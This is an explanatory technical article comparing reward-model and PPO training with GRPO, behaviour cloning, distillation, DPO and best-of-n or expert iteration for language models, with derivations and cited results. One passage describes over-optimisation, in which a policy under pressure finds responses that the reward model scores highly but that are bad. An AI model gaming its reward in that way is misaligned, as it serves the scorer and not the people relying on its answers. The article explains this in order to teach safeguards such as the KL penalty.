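# Expert iteration, behaviour cloning and direct preference optimisation: alternatives to reward modelling and PPO for aligning language models

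## The reward-model and PPO pipeline, and what each alternative removes

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of documents. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

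The best-known form of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly. The procedure works, but it is expensive and awkward to run, so researchers have looked for ways to leave parts of it out. Behaviour cloning trains the model to copy an expert's responses. Expert iteration repeatedly samples many responses from the model and trains it to copy only the best. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the human comparisons.

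### The three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for this pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a family of models derived from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to give those answers high probability. The resulting model is a *policy*, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

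The second step produces a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

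$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so one can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt and change nothing; Ouyang and colleagues settled the matter by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely, which means minimising

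$$L_{RM} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. If the model scores the winner higher by 1, the pair costs 0.31. If it scores the loser higher by 1, the pair costs 1.31.

Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption because its scores place all responses in a single order, and a group of people may not have one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three people, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. A two-to-one majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which no set of scores can reproduce. Ordinary disagreement is also considerable. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The project's reward models predicted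 the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. These figures are so close to the human agreement rate that a better network would probably not have raised them much.

In the third step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 more prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

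### The objective and its exact solution

Raising the score and doing nothing else would be a mistake. The reward model has learned from text of the kind that the fine-tuned model writes, and away from such text its scores mean little. A policy under enough pressure finds responses that score high and are bad, a failure known as over-optimisation. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a *reference model* π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning:

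$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\; r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|x)\bigr)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Each nat lowers the training objective by the coefficient β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty also preserves variety, because a model trained only to maximise reward would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

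This objective has an exact solution, and much of the later theory rests on it. Take one prompt and write the objective as a sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\bigl[\,r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{ref}(y|x) - \beta\log\pi(y|x)\,\bigr] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

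$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\bigr) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised.

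Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.04 |

The weights sum to Z = 1.733, and dividing by it gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.30 under the reference model to 0.74, with a KL penalty of 0.19 nats, for a net value of 0.55. A policy that always answered A would receive the full reward of 1, but its penalty of 0.69 nats would leave a net value of 0.31, barely above the reference model's 0.30. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability above 0.999; with β at 10, it stays close to the reference model and gives A 0.53. A response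 with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so exact optimisation of this objective only reweights what the reference model can already produce.

### PPO, and what GRPO changes

Computing the policy directly from the formula is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 16 billion possible two-token responses. In practice, the trainer samples responses and updates the policy to make the better ones more likely, and PPO is a way of controlling those updates.

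Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round of PPO on a language model, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A *value network*, or critic, estimates from each unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The trainer compares these estimates with the rewards that followed to give each token an *advantage*, which is positive if the response went better than expected from that point and negative if it went worse. The trainer then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with negative advantage.

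Several passes over old samples can push the policy too far, and clipping is the safeguard. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the sample, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

with ε commonly 0.2. A token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage earns credit for rising to 0.12 and none for rising further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. Clipping is still a soft restraint: as Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, explains, it takes away the incentive to leave the range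 without preventing the policy from leaving it.

The usual set-up holds four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network, or critic. The policy and the critic are trained at the same time. According to *SignalReasoner* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in a small model, training the critic roughly doubles memory use, and an inaccurate critic misdirects the policy's updates. The critic is hard to train accurately because it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward model normally scores only the last one. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic. The policy must also generate text throughout training, which is slow.

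Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on mathematical models from the company DeepSeek, introduced the method, which is now a common choice for training on reasoning problems. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments. Each response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the error that caused the failure. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

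When every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO with this filter and also removes the KL penalty. It is less clear that the filter helps in practice, because Lian trained models on an arithmetic game and got the best results from DAPO with the filter switched off.

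*DeepSeekMath*, the first paper to use GRPO, trained a reward model and scored every response with it. Later work on reasoning replaced the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that checks a response against something known, for example by comparing the final number with the answer key or running submitted code on a set of tests. Zeng and colleagues' description of GRPO as needing no estimated reward model is therefore true of many current uses, though not of the first. With a verifier and no KL penalty, GRPO keeps only the policy from PPO's four networks, but it is still reinforcement learning.

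### Where the responses come from

Methods also differ in the text they learn from. Data are *on-policy* if the model being trained wrote them and *off-policy* if an earlier or different model did. A model that trains on its own answers from a minute ago is learning on-policy, or very nearly, while one that trains on answers from GPT-4 is learning off-policy. *Offline* training uses a dataset fixed in advance, such as a downloaded file of 50,000 comparisons. *Online* training, such as PPO, samples and scores new responses as it goes. Offline training commonly starts with on-policy data. For example, a team samples responses from its fine-tuned model, has people compare them, and trains that same model on those comparisons. The data are on-policy at the first step and slightly less so after each update, as the model changes.

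Offline training depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the kinds of response that the trained policy may produce. If labelers compared only A and B in the example above, the data contain no information about C. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the reference model gives the third answer zero probability and the data never include it. A policy can then minimise the DPO loss and still put probability on the third answer, whereas the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives it zero probability.

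### The methods side by side

*DeepSeekMath* offers a compact way to compare all these methods, by writing the direction of each one's update in a common form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t c_t\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here D is the source of the responses, |y| is a response's length in tokens, and c_t is a coefficient that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the t-th token. In behaviour cloning, D is a dataset of demonstrations and c_t is always 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the single-round version of expert iteration, samples responses from the model and in effect sets c_t to 1 for those that pass a check and 0 for the rest. PPO and GRPO derive c_t from the advantage, so it can be negative. DPO makes c_t positive for the chosen response in a pair and negative for the rejected one.

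Dropping the reward model and dropping reinforcement learning are separate decisions. Expert iteration can do without PPO but keep the reward model to select which responses to copy. GRPO with a verifier uses reinforcement learning without a reward model. DPO on a fixed dataset uses neither, but online DPO usually uses a reward model to label the new pairs. In the table, "scorer" means the reward model, verifier, human rater or other language model that ranks or filters responses during the procedure.

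| Method | Human or automatic signal | Scorer needed? | Fresh samples drawn? | Bad responses used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations | No | No | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Human comparisons (through a reward model) or automatic checks | Yes: reward model or verifier | Once, before training | No, discarded |
| Expert iteration | Same as rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yes: reward model or verifier | Yes, every round | Usually discarded |
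| DPO, offline | Preference pairs | No, once the pairs have labels | No | Yes, as the rejected half of each pair |
| DPO, online | Preference judgements on new pairs | Yes: usually a reward model, sometimes a language model or a person | Yes | Yes, as the rejected half of each pair |
| PPO with a reward model | Human comparisons | Yes: reward model | Yes | Yes, through negative advantages |
| GRPO with a reward model | Human comparisons or automatic labels | Yes: reward model | Yes | Yes, through negative advantages |
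| PPO or GRPO with a verifier | Answer keys, tests or proof checks | Yes: verifier, no reward model | Yes | Yes, through negative advantages |

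## Behaviour cloning: learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of the PPO pipeline, is behaviour cloning under another name. Robotics researchers were using it in the 1980s, for instance to make a vehicle steer like a human driver, and much of the theory comes from their field.

### The cloning loss

Given a dataset D of prompts x with demonstrated responses y, cloning minimises

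$$L_{BC}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log \pi(y|x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss on a demonstrated token is 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01. During training the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it has to predict from the tokens it has generated itself.

Treat the demonstrator as a probability distribution π_E. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss for one prompt becomes

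$$-\sum_y \pi_E(y|x)\log\pi(y|x) = H(\pi_E) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi\bigr)$$

Training cannot change the entropy H(π_E), which measures how varied the demonstrator's answers are, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) builds its analysis on this equivalence.

The KL-penalised reward objective amounts to minimising KL(π‖π*), with the model's distribution first, while cloning puts the demonstrator's first. If the model can match its target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same policy, so the order matters only when it cannot. Minimising them then leads to different compromises. Suppose a demonstrator gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and a bad answer, C, the other 2%, and a weak model can represent only the two policies below.

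| Policy | A | B | C | KL(demonstrator‖policy) | KL(policy‖demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Cloning selects the spread policy, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. The cloning loss heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something the demonstrator often does, but only lightly for doing things the demonstrator rarely does. The model therefore spreads its probability over everything in the demonstrations.

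Even a perfect copy has this property in a milder form. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic on eleven relabelled symbols so that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on mathematics it already knew. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting value from the result. Working forwards and working backwards can each solve both kinds of problem, but each suits a different kind better. The team picked a strategy at random for each demonstration. The cloned model also picked at random on new problems, so it used the less suitable strategy half the time and got about 80% of the answers right.

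*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the cloning update as a reinforcement-learning update. The implied reward is zero unless a sampled response matches the demonstration exactly, so a correct answer in different words gets no reward. For an exact match, the reward is 1/π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the response. A demonstration with probability 0.001 therefore has a reward of 1,000. DFT, one method in the survey, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which reduces the influence of demonstrations to which the model gives low probability.

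### What cloning takes for granted

Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate every demonstration, whether or not it is worth copying. If one in fifty demonstrations contains an error, a model that reproduces their distribution perfectly will make an error one time in fifty.

The demonstrations must also cover the situations the model will meet, which depends partly on collecting the right prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language-processing tasks with instructions attached. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did worse than the one trained on the labelers' demonstrations, because nearly half of those prompts asked for open-ended writing and few resembled the public tasks. It is harder to cover the situations that arise partway through a response. A dataset may include every kind of question but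 no half-finished solution with a mistake in its third line, because competent demonstrators seldom make mistakes. A model that does make one must then continue a text unlike any it has learned from.

Finally, the demonstrator must not rely on knowledge that the model lacks. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian outside the camera's view, the recording doesn't show why, and a system trained on it can only learn to brake at odd moments. The same problem arises for language models when a labeler looks up an answer.

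### How errors compound

If a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens, independently, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in 100 tokens (1 − 0.999^100) and 63% in 1,000. The effect of an error depends on whether the model recovers. If it recovers at once, a 1,000-token response contains one bad token on average. If it never recovers and every later token is bad too, the average is 4.9 bad tokens in a 100-token response and 368 in a 1,000-token response, about 75 times as many in a response ten times as long.

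Ross and Bagnell turned this into a general bound. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and the copy has an error rate of ε on situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, the copy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil. With ε at 0.001 and T at 1,000, the bound is 1,000, which is the largest possible total cost, so it permits complete failure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that cloning does this badly on some problems.

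Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. The training data therefore show how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total loss once the expert takes over, the excess loss is about uTε. This grows linearly with the length T when recovery is quick, but still quadratically when one mistake ruins everything that follows. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms the quadratic case by giving a problem on which no algorithm can do better, even if it can query the expert at will.

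### When length stops mattering

For years the quadratic bound looked like a basic defect of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic loss, which language models use anyway, the dependence on length can disappear altogether. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

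$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J is expected total reward, π̂ is the cloned policy, n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward for a whole response, and |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent. Length does not appear in the formula, but it can come back through any of the terms, so the result holds under these conditions:

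- The model can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum however long the response is. A single verdict of right or wrong on the whole answer satisfies this. A reward of up to 1 for every token does not, and the bound then grows in proportion to length.
- The model uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, so that log|Π| does not grow with length. Separate parameters for each position bring back another factor of length.

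The proof works because it measures error per response instead of per token. If the learner and the expert each choose an action at every step of a response, the probability that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them writes the response, so low error on the expert's data guarantees low error in use. The 63% calculation holds the error rate per token fixed as the response gets longer. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions that rate falls, because longer demonstrations contain more to learn from. If the chance of any error in a response is 5%, the rate per token is about 0.05% at 100 tokens and 0.005% at 1,000.

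People and language models do not always give the same answer to the same question, and the guarantee is weaker for such experts. The error still need not depend on length, but it shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. If rewards also accumulate token by token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, as in the old theory.

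Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural-network experts with copies of the same architecture. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the episodes from 50 steps to 500 did not make the copies noticeably worse. On their language task, where a small transformer closes a sequence of brackets in the right order, the copies did get worse with length. They suggest that longer bracket sequences need a more complicated expert, and the size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, did rise. This is plausible, but the only test on language still did not show that performance is independent of length.

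The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the model can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it fails, for example when a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs. They measure the gap between two policies by squared Hellinger distance, which stays bounded however much the distributions differ. Even if the model can represent a policy close to the expert, cloning may find one that is further away by a factor proportional to sequence length. Every loss that adds up errors token by token has this limitation. Some algorithms avoid it in principle, but the team shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simple class of models.

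Xu and colleagues reply that the length factor comes from the choice of measure. In KL divergence, which cloning minimises, the copy ends up nearly as close to the expert as any available policy, with no factor for length, although the error from finite data does grow in proportion to length. This clarifies the source of the factor, but even the best available policy can still be far from the expert on long responses, because the KL divergence between whole responses is a sum over tokens. If that policy is off by 0.001 nats per token, the total is 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

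### Early evidence from chat models

InstructGPT's results led many developers to regard cloning as only a first step. Labelers preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the baseline's 73.4% of the time. The baseline appears to be the supervised 175-billion-parameter model, to which Ouyang and colleagues compared all their systems. PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation and the supervised stage took 4.9, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. The PPO model also benefited from the labelers' rankings, which the supervised model never used, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra labels.

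*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could learn to answer well from a few good demonstrations. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, 750 mostly from forums and how-to articles and 250 from their own writing and an existing task collection. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% against Google's Bard and in 43% against GPT-4, all as they stood in April 2023. LIMA also beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a smaller test with 2,000 examples, filtering forum answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

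Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, concluding that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use. Their evidence supports the part about format better than the part about knowledge, because human preferences depend strongly on format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on 1,000 LIMA-style examples with one trained on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The model trained on solutions was much more accurate on such problems, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-style model's answers, many of which were wrong.

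*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found the same split in models trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated these imitators highly, but on standard tests the imitators did no better than their base models, and broad imitation either failed to improve their answers to factual questions or made them worse. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without the knowledge behind it. They also learned its caution and wrote noticeably less toxic text than the base models, so imitation can be useful when the goal is to copy a style.

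### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

When demonstrations contain facts the model has not learned, behaviour cloning would be expected to teach it to answer confidently without the relevant knowledge. John Schulman, PPO's lead author, made this argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. Suppose a labeler correctly writes that a treaty dates from 1648, but the model has not learned the date. Training makes the model more likely to answer "1648", but also more likely to give a definite year for other dates it has not learned. If the labeler instead writes "I don't know" when the model has learned the date, training teaches it to give that reply to questions it could answer. The labeler cannot avoid both errors without knowing what the model has learned.

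A reward can avoid this problem because it applies to the model's own answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The trainer only needs to know which answers are correct.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to give answers it doesn't know makes it hallucinate. They asked a pretrained PaLM 2 model each factual question many times, with different example prompts, to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong that it could previously answer. This decline was roughly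 proportional to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early prevented most of the decline, because the model had fitted few of the unknown examples by then.

These results support a narrower version of Schulman's mechanism. Unknown facts in the data do little harm until the model has memorised them, and the experiment used short factual questions rather than long conversational answers. The practical lesson is to train for fewer passes or to leave out facts the model cannot already recall.

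### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation replaces the human demonstrator with a stronger model, the teacher, whose outputs are cheap and plentiful. The disappointing imitators of 2023 were trained this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the company DeepSeek, reported a much better result on reasoning. The company fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 responses, mostly worked solutions, that it had curated with the help of R1, its large reasoning model. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

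| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation performed much better and used less computation on the small model. The comparison excludes the computation used to train R1, which itself relied on reinforcement learning, so it shows that cloning can pass on an ability with little computation once some model has it. Two differences probably explain why this worked when imitating ChatGPT had not. R1's responses include the intermediate steps, so the student learns from the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning samples that reached the wrong answer, whereas nobody had checked most of ChatGPT's conversations for accuracy.

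The student still learns only from texts that the teacher wrote. *On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to this problem: the student writes the response, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. A common form of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where π_T is the teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), who developed the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, modelled it on interactive imitation learning. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, and because its distribution comes first in the divergence, it can settle on some of the teacher's answers without spreading itself over all of them. The teacher grades every token, while a verifier gives one verdict per response. The method does require access to the teacher's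 probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone ordinary distillation and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours.

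This advantage is compatible with the theory of Foster and colleagues, who found that interaction with the expert brings no general benefit when the model can represent that expert. A small student usually cannot represent a large teacher. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning needs a great many demonstrations to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger needs only a few episodes because it can get the first step wrong and learn the correction. They admit that the example is artificial, but a small model is in a similar position if it cannot match its teacher's phrasing but can still learn to repair a calculation.

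### Generalisation and forgetting

By 2025 many researchers thought that cloned models memorise their training tasks, while reinforcement learning teaches something more general. The main source of this view was *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained a model on a card game about combining four numbers to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. They then tested it with those cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Before the main training, the model solved 11.5% of these altered games. More supervised training reduced this to 3.4%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a street-navigation task that switched from compass directions to left and right, accuracy per step fell from 80.8% to 1.3% under supervised training and rose to 91.8% under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still needed a short supervised stage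 first, because without it the model did not follow the required output format.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure to the training prompts. In the standard set-up, every prompt states the rules in the same words, so the model can fit the demonstrations without using them. When the prompts stated varied rules, supervised models could handle new rules in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning also helped them with harder problems. The original result therefore holds for cloning on narrow data, as the coverage assumption implies.

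The results of reinforcement learning also depend on which strategies the demonstrations contain. After the cloning stage in their arithmetic experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, to longer problems. The model trained on demonstrations of both strategies learned when to use each and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models trained on only the forwards strategy levelled off at about 60%, and those trained on only the backwards strategy at about 50%. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its demonstrations. Varied demonstrations make a cloned model less accurate at first, because it picks among strategies at random, but they allow later reinforcement learning to favour the strategy that works best for each problem.

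Fine-tuning can also damage unrelated abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that performed equally well on a new task and found that those trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. Many policies may solve a task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model because it reweights responses the model already produces. Cloning moves the model towards the demonstrator's policy, however far away that is. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the supervised loss itself was not the cause.

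*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with language models. It found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it used on-policy data, not because of the KL penalty or the way it computes advantages. Supervised training on responses the model generated at the start of each epoch also reduced forgetting considerably, so the data did not have to come from the latest version of the model.

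## Rejection sampling and expert iteration: learning from the model's own best outputs

A language model can generate its own demonstrations if a scorer selects the good ones. The best of several attempts is usually better than a typical one, so this method doesn't require a better demonstrator. The training data also stay close to what the model already generates, which tends to limit forgetting.

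### Best-of-n

Best-of-n involves no training. The model samples n responses to a prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the winner. The procedure still defines a policy, which has an exact formula when no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response scores lower than y. For y to win, the other n − 1 responses must all score lower, and any of the n samples may be the winner, so

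$$\pi_n(y|x) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y|x)$$

With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile of the model's own scores becomes 3.3 times as likely as before, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence from the base model is the average of log n + (n−1) log F(y) over winning responses. A winner's F has density nu^(n−1) between 0 and 1, which makes the average of log F equal to −1/n, so

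$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The divergence grows slowly, to 3.2 nats at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. When scores can tie, the formula gives an upper limit. If a verifier marks responses only right or wrong and half of them are right, best-of-n can at most double a response's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is.

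Best-of-n achieves high reward relative to how far it moves from the base model. If the reward is a response's percentile among the base model's scores, best-of-4 averages 80 at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective reaches 80.4 at the same divergence. Best-of-n is therefore a demanding standard for trained policies, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that researchers often use it as a baseline for PPO. Its drawback is that the model must generate n responses for every one it returns.

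### Cloning the winners, and the link to the policy gradient

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves this computation into training by training the model to imitate the responses that the scorer accepts. Meta used it in one stage of training Llama 2 and Llama 3. Lambert suggests sampling at least 10 to 30 responses per prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.

This looks like supervised learning, but with right-or-wrong rewards its first step is also a step of reinforcement learning. The expected reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y|x) r(x,y) over all responses. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the expected reward is

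$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\bigr]$$

If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failures add nothing to the average. The average is then the cloning gradient on the successes, multiplied by the success rate p(x). REINFORCE, an early reinforcement-learning algorithm, follows this gradient directly.

PPO and GRPO also learn from failures, because they subtract a baseline from the reward. This reduces noise in the gradient without changing its expected value, since the average of ∇log π over the model's own responses is zero. On a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, cloning gives each success a weight of 1. With a baseline of 0.9, each success has a weight of 0.1 and each failure −0.9, so a failure counts nine times as much as a success.

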